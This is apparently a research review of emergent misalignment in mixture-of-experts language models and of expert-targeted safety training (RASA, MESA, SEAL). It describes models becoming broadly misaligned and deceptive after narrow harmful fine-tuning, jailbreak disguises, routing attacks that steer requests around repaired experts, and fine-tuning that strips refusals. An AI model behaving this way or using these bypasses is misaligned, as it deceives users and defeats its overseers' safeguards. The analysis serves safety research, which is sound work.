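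Emergent misalignment differs from loss of refusal because it shows up on harmless questions such as "What is your wish?". In the same replication, GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of harmful requests after training on insecure code, compared with 99.0% before. But it scored only 26.9% on a test of deception, compared with 50.0% after training on secure code. A model can therefore keep refusing harmful requests while its behaviour gets worse elsewhere, and a sparse model that resists emergent misalignment won't necessarily keep its refusals.

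### The containment hypothesis

The containment hypothesis is that narrow training changes a few experts and leaves the rest intact. Training on insecure code, for example, would mainly change the experts that handle code, and a later question about marriage would go to experts that the training barely changed.

There is a plausible mechanism for this. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that narrow training spreads because models store features, their internal representations of concepts, in overlapping form. Strengthening one feature then also strengthens harmful features close to it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models do, and that the difference grows with sparsity. If less overlap means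 less spread, sparser models should contain the damage better. (The low neuron overlap that Yan and colleagues reported in Qwen3-30B-A3B adds little to this argument, since chance would produce about as little.)

Containment works only if different experts process the harmful examples and unrelated questions. This is doubtful if every expert handles moral content. In *Output Dilution* (2026), classifiers reading moral information from individual experts in OLMoE were about equally accurate for all of them. The Gini coefficient of their accuracy, which is 0 when all experts score the same, stayed below 0.03 in every layer. This is limited evidence that the experts are alike, because accuracies tend to lie close together anyway. If half the experts scored 76% and the other half 84%, the coefficient would be only 0.025. And as with refusal, information that a classifier can read from an expert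 may not affect what the model does.

For the harmful behavior to stay contained, training must also change mainly the experts. Researchers usually train attention as well. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, applied LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward layers, so the harmful examples could alter parameters that process every token. Routing drift could also spread the behavior by sending ordinary conversation to the altered experts.

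Finally, sparsity can keep the harm from spreading only if the harmful behaviour doesn't depend on something all the experts share, and there is some evidence that it does depend on something shared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small group of directions in the residual stream that existed before any harmful training. Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing them only from the parameter updates left the rate at 26.6%, so limiting the parameter changes was not enough to prevent broad misalignment.

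Attention may also be involved. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their connection to misalignment in several separately fine-tuned models. Three of the top five locations were the same in every model. If sparse models also depend on the residual stream and attention in this way, changing only a few experts could still affect answers on every subject.

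### Less misalignment at higher sparsity

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, provides the main evidence that sparsity limits the spread of narrow harmful training. It fine-tuned Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, and found a negative correlation between sparsity and emergent misalignment. The three models leave 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% of their routed experts idle, respectively. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest, the rate of emergent misalignment reportedly stayed below 1% even when training updated every parameter.

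Three models are too few to establish a trend. If misalignment had nothing to do with sparsity, three models would still fall in this order by chance one time in six. The models also come from three developers, each with its own training data and safety training. Mixtral is the oldest, and in *SAFEX* it refused far fewer plain harmful requests than Qwen3-30B-A3B did before any further training.

The number of active parameters would explain the order just as well as sparsity. From least to most sparse, the three models use 13 billion, 3.6 billion and 3.3 billion parameters per token. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need models that differ in sparsity but use the same number of parameters per token.

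The workshop paper also fine-tuned specific experts on harmful data, which could test containment more directly. The most informative version would train only the experts used most on the harmful examples and freeze attention, the router and all the other experts. If the model still became broadly misaligned, limiting the changes to a few experts would not have contained the damage. Training the same number of randomly chosen experts would show whether the choice of experts mattered.

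### Almost no misalignment in Nemotron

In January 2026, a small team tested Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model that uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters per token. Besides experts and some attention layers, it has Mamba layers, which compress earlier tokens into a running summary instead of looking back at each one. The team trained it on 6,000 examples of either insecure or secure code, once with LoRA and once by updating every parameter. They then put 24 questions to the original model and 34 checkpoints (copies saved during training), asking each question 50 times, for 42,000 responses in total.

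The highest misalignment rate at any checkpoint was 7 of 1,200 responses (about 0.6%), and it fell to 1 of 1,200 by the end of that run. Training on insecure code still had a very slight effect. After full training, nine of 10,800 responses expressed a wish to be free of constraints, while the original model and the versions trained on secure code produced no such responses.

The team trained each version only once, so another run might have gone differently. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the responses from nine checkpoints. For the other 26, they searched the responses for keywords and read some of them, which could miss misaligned answers that used unexpected words. They also didn't train a dense model for comparison, and GPT-4o can't serve as one because OpenAI hasn't said whether it is dense or sparse.

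A dense model might well have done about as well on the same data:

- In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the dense Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 2.1% of the time in its usual chat format after training on insecure code, and 4.8% in a plainer format.
- Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which insecure code caused no emergent misalignment at all in the dense Qwen3-32B, although medical data produced a rate of about 42%.
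- Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, all apparently dense, on insecure code. Their average rate on the original eight questions was 0.00.

Training on insecure code seems to have little effect on many open-weight models, with or without experts, so a near-zero result with this dataset is weak evidence about the effect of sparsity.

Nemotron's Mamba layers are another possible explanation. Of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, only Qwen3.8-27B showed practically no change on any dataset, and it also combines Mamba layers with attention. They suggest that LoRA had less effect on this model because it couldn't alter how 48 of the 64 layers pass information between tokens. That can't fully explain the Nemotron result, since Nemotron's rate also stayed near zero when training updated every parameter. But Mamba layers might protect a model for some other reason,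 and Nemotron's safety training might also have protected it.

### Large sparse models do become misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models separately on insecure and secure code, usually in two runs with different random seeds. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model rate the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code. An asterisk marks a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

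| Model | Design | Total parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MoE | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | MoE | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MoE | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | MoE | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
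| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | MoE | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoE | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 8B | 0.07 | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and both are MoE models, so sparsity doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. These results don't show that sparsity makes it more likely either. Seven of the 12 models are sparse, so two models picked at random would both be sparse about 32% of the time.

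The two Qwen3 instruction models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B, have the same sparsity, since both use 8 of 128 experts per token. Only the larger one became misaligned, so sparsity can't account for that difference.

Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise model size. Total parameter count correlated with the size of the effect across these models and GPT-4o (r = 0.67), and they suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters, but the evidence for it is weak. The dense Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average effect than Qwen3-235B (1.53 against 1.12) and missed the "consistent" label only because its first run had p = 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off. The set also has no dense model above 70 billion parameters, so the effect of very large size can't be separated from the effect of sparsity.

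Other researchers have found the same effect in large sparse models. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after training on insecure code, and further training on helpful and harmless examples improved its answers to standard questions. But even after about 43,000 of these examples, the model was still misaligned when a system prompt set up a coding task. Most of the tests described here use only everyday questions, so they could miss misalignment that appears in contexts resembling the harmful training.

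*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compares two large MoE models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o rated the answers for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Alignment, original | Alignment, secure code | Alignment, insecure code | Coherence, secure code | Coherence, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
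| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

The sparse models' alignment scores fell sharply, but their writing also became much less coherent, and a judge may rate garbled text as misaligned. This probably doesn't fully explain the result for Qwen3-235B, which was slightly more coherent after training on insecure code than on secure code but scored 21 points lower on alignment. It is harder to tell for Qwen3.5-397B, because its coherence was 34 points lower after insecure code and the judge gave a usable alignment score to only 140 of the 240 answers.

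### Training length

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had almost finished learning to write insecure code. In both of its runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment until after that. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

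This could explain part of the apparent effect of size. If a large model learns the task sooner but trains for the same number of steps, more of its training is unnecessary. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose a different learning rate for each model, so the strength of the training may have differed between models. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

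A fair comparison would therefore test dense and sparse models when they have learned the task equally well, not after the same number of steps. This matters even if there is no safe stopping point. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found none that clearly gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

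Early stopping also worked much less well with harmful medical advice. All 12 models, including the sparse ones, became misaligned on the 240 sentences before they could reach 90% of the task performance. Some of those sentences concern harm and human safety, so the models may partly be repeating what they learned rather than extending it to new subjects. Still, the result gives no sign that experts keep the effects of this kind of training from spreading.

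### The optimiser and model size

An optimiser is the rule that turns each training signal into a change in the model's parameters. In work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason trained Qwen3 models of four sizes with four optimisers on four harmful datasets. The choice of optimiser changed the misalignment rate by a factor of up to seven. Lion caused the most misalignment and Muon the least, and large differences remained between models at the same training loss.

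Part of the reason seems to be how each optimiser spreads its changes. Lion and the widely used Adam concentrate the LoRA update in a few directions, while Muon spreads it almost evenly over many. When Jason and colleagues added a penalty on concentrated updates, training on insecure code with Adam no longer caused emergent misalignment. A fourth optimiser, SGD, didn't fit the pattern. Its updates were the most concentrated, yet the same penalty made its results worse.

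They also compared 12 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. Above 1 billion parameters, all had roughly the same misalignment rate, and neither size nor family had a systematic effect. The largest is presumably Qwen3-235B, a sparse model, which apparently did about as badly as much smaller dense ones. This result contradicts the threshold Schreiber and Goldstein propose, perhaps because the two teams used different training settings and questions.

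Domingues and colleagues found no clear effect of size either. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, before and after training on 13 harmful datasets. It expresses each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where r is the rate of the harmful behaviour. If a model deceives in 20% of cases before training and 60% afterwards, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. (Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, which may have inflated its score.) Llama-3.3-70B came second at 0.306, well above Gemma-4-31B at 0.079.

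These models all appear to be dense, so EMERGE can't measure the effect of sparsity. But they differ so much from one another that comparing one sparse model with one dense model would tell us very little. A researcher who chose Ministral as the dense model would probably conclude that sparsity protects against the spread of harmful training, while one who chose Gemma-4-31B might conclude the opposite.

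### Earlier safety training

Differences in safety training could also be mistaken for an effect of sparsity, but it isn't clear in which direction they would shift the results. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found emergent misalignment in models with no earlier safety training, so it doesn't depend on that training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B was less affected than its base model, but the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 was more affected than its base model, with average effects of 3.74 and 1.82 respectively.

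Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, but they also tended to lose more after fine-tuning on secure code. Their starting alignment didn't predict the difference between the two losses. Better-aligned models may have more to lose from any further training. If a study of sparse models compares each model only with its original version, without a run on secure code, its measure of emergent misalignment would therefore include alignment lost through ordinary fine-tuning.

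### Containing the damage without experts

Orgad and colleagues reduced this spread in models that were mainly dense. They fine-tuned a model on a narrow harmful dataset, such as bad medical advice, and used its answers to find the few parameters that contributed most to the behaviour but little to ordinary tasks. They then removed those parameters from the original model and fine-tuned it on the same harmful data. The model still learned to give bad medical advice, but it gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects.

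In most cases, removing the parameters identified from one dataset also reduced the spread from another. For example, removing the parameters associated with bad medical advice could protect a model later fine-tuned on risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Removing random parameters, or the ones that help a model answer harmful requests, did not reduce the spread.

Harmful training on quite different subjects seems to spread partly through the same parameters, which is a problem for the containment hypothesis. Keeping medicine and finance in separate experts wouldn't help much if harmful training on either subject also changed those shared parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* suggests that training tends to change them because the general solution is more stable and more efficient, even though models can learn the narrow task alone.

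Sparsity could still help if the shared parameters were in experts that narrow training rarely activates. Researchers could check this by finding the corresponding parameters in Qwen3-235B and counting how many are in attention, in experts that the harmful examples often activate, and in the other experts. Only the parameters in the last group would change little during the harmful training.

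## Can safety training be adapted to sparse models?

Researchers have adapted safety training to sparse models in at least three ways, and each made small MoE models answer fewer harmful requests with little loss of general ability. It is less clear whether handling the experts differently helped, because two of the methods were compared with ordinary safety training that seems to have been badly tuned, and the third was not compared with ordinary safety training at all.

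### How safety training can take a shortcut

Ordinary safety fine-tuning rewards a model for refusing, regardless of how it produces the refusal. In February 2026, Liang and colleagues argued that an MoE model can therefore learn to refuse by using different experts, while the experts that produce harmful answers change little.

Take a layer that uses two experts per token, and consider only how far each expert pushes the residual stream towards refusal. For a disguised request, the router selects expert A, which contributes −3 and has a weight of 0.6, and expert C, which contributes 2 and has a weight of 0.4. The total is −1, so the model answers. Expert B would contribute 4, but the router doesn't select it. Training the model to refuse this request could then go as follows:

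1. The training signal lowers A's score and raises C's, because less of A and more of C would bring the model closer to refusing. It also begins to correct A's parameters.
2. A's score falls below B's, so B takes its place. If B and C have equal weights, the total is now 3, and the model refuses.
3. A no longer processes the request and gets no further training signal from it, so the correction stops, possibly long before it is complete.
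4. Later, a new disguise raises A's score again. A still pushes towards answering, and the model may comply.

The shortcut depends on the router changing faster than the faulty expert. To test this, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading disguised requests. They then made the fine-tuned model use the same experts for those requests and let it reply freely. If it had refused only because it used different experts, it should now stop refusing.

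The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless, for three kinds of disguise. "Full" means ordinary fine-tuning of every parameter, and RASA is the alternative that Liang and colleagues propose.

| Disguise | Original model | Full | Full, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Second | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
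| Third | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Restoring the original routing removed between 51% and 73% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, so much of the new refusal depended on the changed routing. Mixtral showed a similar drop of about 40 points. Liang and colleagues take the remaining improvement as a sign that full fine-tuning also repaired some of the experts.

RASA's small drops are less impressive than they look. Full fine-tuning moved the routing five to nine times further from the original than RASA did, so restoring the original routing was a much smaller change to the RASA model.

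After full fine-tuning, the experts that Liang and colleagues considered faulty were still active 82% to 85% as often as before, which is some evidence against a complete bypass. Another explanation is that the router and the experts changed together, so the new expert parameters work properly only with the new routing. Restoring the old routing would then weaken refusal even if training hadn't bypassed any expert. Forcing the fine-tuned model's routing onto the original model would help test this. If the shortcut explanation is right, the original model should start to refuse with no change to its experts.

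### RASA: repairing selected experts

RASA starts with pairs of requests that have the same harmful purpose. The model must refuse the plain version and answer the disguised one, and RASA discards any pair that doesn't fit. For every expert, it then calculates

$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{disguised}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain})$$

An expert that is active on 20% of the disguised text and 8% of the plain text has a Δ of 0.12. RASA treats the experts with the highest values as safety-critical and alternates between two kinds of training:

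- With the router and all other experts frozen, it trains the selected experts to refuse the disguised requests. Another language model writes the refusals, so that the experts don't just learn one stock phrase.
- With all the experts frozen, it trains the router to treat disguised requests like plain ones. The loss is the average over the layers of the KL divergence between the router's mean probabilities on the two sets.

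The first step keeps the router from avoiding the faulty experts while those experts are being trained. The second makes it harder for a disguised prompt to reach experts that RASA hasn't repaired. Liang and colleagues ran three rounds of these two steps, selecting the experts again for each batch.

Pairing the requests removes most of the topic confound, since both versions ask for the same thing. But as with *SAFEX*, an expert with a high Δ may process only the style of the disguise.

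The next table gives the results after training on all three disguises, in percent, with over-refusal measured on XSTest.

| Model | Version | Harmless replies, by disguise | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Original | 47 / 10 / 24 | 17 | 38 | 62 |
| OLMoE | RASA | 100 / 100 / 98 | 24 | 42 | 71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | 4 / 4 / 9 | 5 | 74 | 94 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RASA | 100 / 100 / 100 | 24 | 81 | 92 |

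With a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, OLMoE's rates were slightly lower, at 93% to 96%. Mixtral reached at least 97%, with over-refusal of about 19%. General ability remained largely intact, but the repaired Qwen model refused almost five times as many harmless questions as the original.

These tests used new harmful requests but the same kinds of disguise as the training. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen on only one kind, it gave harmless replies to between 0% and 50% of requests disguised in the other two ways. OLMoE generalised somewhat better. Conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns were even harder to defend against. When an attacker adapted to the model's replies, RASA raised OLMoE's share of harmless replies from 0% to only 20%, and a version trained on whole conversations raised it to between 45% and 55%.

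The two baselines designed for MoE models hardly improved safety. One suppresses certain experts without training. The other, SafeMoE, is meant to preserve existing refusal during later fine-tuning, so its small effect isn't surprising.

### Did RASA find the right experts?

Liang and colleagues tested whether the selected experts were necessary by resetting them to their original parameters in the repaired OLMoE. The share of harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%, compared with 92% when they reset the same number of random experts. To test whether the repaired experts were sufficient, they copied only those experts into the original model, and the share of harmless replies rose from 10% to 74%.

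The necessity test was bound to show a large difference. RASA had changed only the selected experts and the router, so resetting those experts undid most of the training, while most of the random experts had no changes to undo. The sufficiency test is more informative because it shows that the repaired experts can produce most of the added refusal even with the original router. Neither test shows whether these experts were responsible for the harmful answers before the repair.

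When Liang and colleagues ran the same procedure on randomly chosen experts instead of carefully selected ones, the models became about as safe against the disguise used in training and were often safer against the other two. But they also refused 22 to 72 percentage points more of the harmless questions, and OLMoE's score for truthful answers fell by up to 31 points. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the routing shortcut. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a procedure that freezes the router while the experts learn, although changes in lower layers can still affect routing in higher ones. A simpler explanation seems to be that almost any group of experts can learn to refuse, and that careful selection mainly limits the side effects.

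Training the router alone had almost no effect. In OLMoE, 18% of replies were harmless under the first disguise and 8% under the second, no better than in the original model. Making the router treat disguised requests like plain ones was therefore not enough to make the model refuse them.

Selecting about 10% to 15% of the experts gave the best balance, since larger selections reduced general ability and increased over-refusal. Liang and colleagues describe this as 10% to 15% per layer, but in OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the selected experts were in the first four layers and none were in the top ten layers. Over a whole training run, RASA selected 234 to 265 different experts. The first four layers contain only 256, so RASA must have retrained at least 79% of the experts in those layers at some point. So in OLMoE, RASA came closer to retraining the bottom of the network than to repairing a few faulty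 experts throughout it.

The location of the top experts also depended on how Liang and colleagues ranked them. When they averaged Δ over all batches before selecting, the top 128 experts were spread almost evenly over the 16 layers. They explain that Δ varies much more between batches in the lower layers, so experts there often rank highest in a single batch without having a higher average.

### MESA: spreading safety over more experts

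*MESA*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, starts from the view that refusal depends on too few experts. Its method trains more experts but avoids the busiest and the most idle. According to *MESA*, the experts busiest on harmful requests are already well aligned, so more training would improve them little. Idle experts have room to learn, but the router would have to change a lot to use them.

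The method first counts how often the model uses each expert on 500 safety examples and 500 general ones. It ranks the experts from f = 0 for the busiest to f = 100 for the most idle, and gives each a cost:

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + \alpha)(100 - f)^2}$$

The training cost is lowest at f = (100 − 2α)/3. With α = 10, the value used for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the minimum is at about f = 27, a little over a quarter of the way down the ranking. The cost is about twice the minimum for the most frequently activated expert and about 20 times the minimum for an expert at f = 90.

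To select the experts, the method uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving a quantity from one distribution to another as cheaply as possible. Here it shifts safety work towards cheaper experts without departing too far from how the model already uses them. The same idea gives the router a target for each harmful request:

$$\pi_i \propto P_i\, e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$$

P_i is the original router's probability for expert i, and ε controls how strongly the costs affect the targets. Suppose the router gives two experts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first expert's cost is 0.69ε higher. This halves the first expert's probability relative to the second's, so the targets become 0.43 and 0.57. For harmless requests, the cost is zero and the target is the original routing.

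Training then updates the selected experts and the router together. The loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on safety data plus a penalty for missing the routing targets. The data consists of 15,000 safety examples and 15,000 general ones.

The table compares the results with other kinds of training. "Safe" is the percentage of safe replies on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests. MBPP+ tests coding. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, and the *SAFEX* repair retrains only the experts that *SAFEX* classifies as safety-critical.

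| Training | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: safe | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: GSM8K | Qwen3-30B-A3B: safe | Qwen3-30B-A3B: GSM8K | Qwen3-30B-A3B: MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 16.2 | 95.0 | 65.6 | 62.4 |
| GRPO | 44.1 | 59.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 76.0 |
| *SAFEX* repair | 64.0 | 63.5 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 61.0 |
| MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 69.4 |

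MESA is clearly ahead in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO comes within about 3 points of MESA on safety and does better on coding, although it was designed for dense models. The main results include no test of over-refusal, so some of MESA's safety could come from refusing harmless requests.

### Does it matter which experts MESA trains?

The case for avoiding idle experts is partly theoretical. *MESA* proves that the smallest router change needed to promote an expert is proportional to 1/√p, where p is how often the router selects it. By this measure, promoting an expert selected 0.1% of the time takes at least ten times as large a change as promoting one selected 10% of the time.

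A second result sets an upper limit on how much changing an expert can damage general ability. The limit is proportional to p × Λ, where Λ measures how sharply the loss rises when the expert's parameters change. The paper assumes that Λ grows faster than 1/p as an expert becomes more idle, so the limit grows without bound. If Λ grew more slowly than 1/p, the same formula would imply that idle experts are the safest to change. The experiments support the assumption to some extent, since training the experts that were least active on general text noticeably reduced general ability.

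The evidence for avoiding the busiest experts is weaker. In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, two alternative cost functions favoured the busiest experts instead of penalising them. The share of safe replies on WildJailbreak was 97.0% and 98.2%, compared with 99.1% for the standard cost function. On a harder benchmark, the share fell from 98.5% to about 93%. Mathematics scores barely changed. The busiest experts seem to be a slightly worse choice, but still a reasonable one.

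Controlling the router mattered much more for general ability. Training the selected experts and the router, apparently without the routing targets, lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's GSM8K score from 96.7% to 49.2%, while the full method kept it at 96.4%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the original routing on harmless requests. Someone could test this by adding the same routing penalty to ordinary fine-tuning of all the experts, which the paper's main comparisons don't include.

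### SEAL: putting safety where every token passes

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, September 2026) instead trained only the shared experts, which the router can't bypass.

SEAL adds LoRA corrections to the three matrices in each shared expert and freezes everything else, including the router and the routed experts. It trains the corrections with direct preference optimisation on 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe replies. The corrections make up 0.06% to 0.25% of the model's parameters and don't slow the model down, because developers can merge them into the existing matrices after training.

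A variant called SEAL++ is designed to preserve the safety that the shared experts already provide. It finds neurons whose activity differs unusually between harmful and harmless requests and penalises changes to them. The topic confound applies to this search too.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after SEAL. For the "after harmful training" column, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned both versions on 300 harmful examples. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

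| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests | After harmful training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 / 15.6 | 66.4 / 57.5 | 86.9 / 74.3 | 49.9 / 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 / 8.5 | 70.1 / 46.8 | 94.1 / 86.5 | 43.9 / 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 / 2.4 | 53.6 / 33.8 | 77.8 / 48.9 | 61.5 / 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 / 1.1 | 31.9 / 24.0 | 53.2 / 47.1 | 69.6 / 69.2 |

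SEAL works well on plain requests, but models trained with it still answered between 24% and 58% of disguised ones. Its results differ from RASA's partly because SEAL didn't train on the disguises used in the test. SEAL++ improved on SEAL by at most 1.2 points on disguised requests. After harmful training, SEAL++ did much better than SEAL in Qwen3.5 but worse in GLM.

To see whether location matters, Meng and colleagues also trained routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE with the same method. With about the same number of trained parameters, the attack success rate on plain requests was 22.2% after training routed experts and 13.1% after training shared ones. Training four to five times as many parameters in the routed experts lowered their rate only to 18.8%. Shared experts also did better under a different training objective. This is good evidence that shared experts are a more efficient place to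 add refusal, at least in this model.

It is still unclear whether shared experts have any advantage over attention, which also processes every token. One could test this by training corrections of the same size in the attention layers. Meng and colleagues also do not report over-refusal rates, and none of their five benchmarks would show whether the model had become too cautious.

Training the shared experts sometimes made refusal more vulnerable to damage in the routed experts. When Meng and colleagues damaged the routed experts of Qwen3.5, the original model answered 5.9% of plain harmful requests and 38.2% of disguised ones, while the SEAL version answered 13.2% and 49.1%. After such damage, GLM also did slightly worse with SEAL on disguised requests, although DeepSeekMoE did far better. Meng and colleagues suggest that the shared expert in Qwen3.5 is too small to make up for the loss,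 since it has 512 neurons compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE. They also think SEAL may change the routing indirectly, even though the router is frozen.

### What each method assumes about refusal

The methods locate the problem in different places, and none of them trains attention.

| | RASA | MESA | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts trained | Selected experts, then the router | Moderately used experts and the router | Shared experts |
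| Assumption | Certain experts cause harmful answers to disguised requests | Refusal depends on too few experts | Shared experts can supply enough refusal by themselves |
| Over-refusal | 24% in both main models | Not in the main results | Not reported |
| Largest model | 47 billion parameters | 30.5 billion | 35 billion |

If RASA's assumption were wrong and the fault lay in attention, the selected experts would have to compensate by making refusal more likely whenever they were active. The model would then probably decline more harmless questions that use those experts and remain vulnerable to disguises that use others. Qwen3-30B-A3B shows both problems to some degree. Its over-refusal rose from 5% to 24%, and training on one disguise protected it poorly against the others. These results suggest that the repair is less precise than RASA's name implies, though they don't prove that the fault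 is in attention.

MESA would gain little from spreading refusal if refusal were already widespread or depended jointly on attention and experts. Any improvement would then come from the safety data and the control of the router. The dispute over safety-critical experts therefore matters for MESA, though the method could still help protect general ability. If MESA does succeed in spreading refusal, a developer would also find it harder to restore refusal from a backup.

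SEAL depends least on where refusal is currently located. It only requires shared experts large enough to produce refusal, which may explain why it held up poorly when Meng and colleagues damaged other parts of Qwen3.5. Concentrating refusal in the shared experts also makes it easier for anyone with the weights to find. But damaging only those experts didn't undo the gains on plain requests. DeepSeekMoE's attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 21.1%, still well below the original model's 60.3% with the same kind of damage.

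SEAL can't be used on models without shared experts, such as Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For models that have them, combining methods might help. When both shared and routed experts were damaged in Qwen1.5-MoE, training both lowered the attack success rate to 4.8%, compared with 16.6% for training shared experts alone. (The abstract of *SEAL* attributes the 4.8% to a combination with "router-level defenses", but the experiment trained the routed experts, not the router.) On disguised requests to the undamaged model, however, the attack success rate was higher after training both (61.8%) than after training shared experts alone (56.5%).

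### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because the attacks used to test it were designed for other models. Only Liang and colleagues built an attack against their own method, RASA. With full access to OLMoE's weights, they tried to steer harmful requests away from the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA.

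This result is encouraging, but it comes from one attack on one small model. The attack also had two aims, obtaining a harmful answer and avoiding the repaired experts. If the repaired experts weren't the main obstacle, avoiding them would only have made the attack weaker. Rerunning it with only the first aim would show whether 12% is close to the worst case.

Meng and colleagues found the weakness in Qwen3.5 by considering attackers who know that the shared experts are protected and damage the routed ones instead. They acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who exploit the details of SEAL++. Their most worrying result for models with public weights is that, after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, the SEAL versions answered between 47% and 87% of harmful requests.

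*MESA* tested its defence against an existing attack on routing that wasn't adapted to that defence. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the attack success rate was 0% for both MESA and ordinary fine-tuning of every parameter, 15.4% for the *SAFEX* repair and 22.7% for GRPO. The conference slides for *MESA* leave out the fine-tuning result but show the other three. In this test, training designed for experts had no advantage over training every parameter. Liang and colleagues found a large advantage in their test, though with a different model and attack.

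### Did ordinary safety training get a fair chance?

In the RASA experiments, one fully fine-tuned version of OLMoE refused every harmless question on XSTest and solved only 1% of the GSM8K problems. The fully fine-tuned Qwen versions refused between 50% and 97% of the harmless questions. RASA uses no general training data, and if full fine-tuning used the same data, these models were trained almost entirely on refusals. A developer who got such poor results would add harmless examples, lower the learning rate or stop training earlier.

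This also weakens the evidence for the shortcut. The models in the routing test appear to be the fully fine-tuned versions of OLMoE, since their safety scores match. Those versions declined between 72% and 100% of the harmless questions, too many for a model to be released. Well-tuned safety training may change the routing much less.

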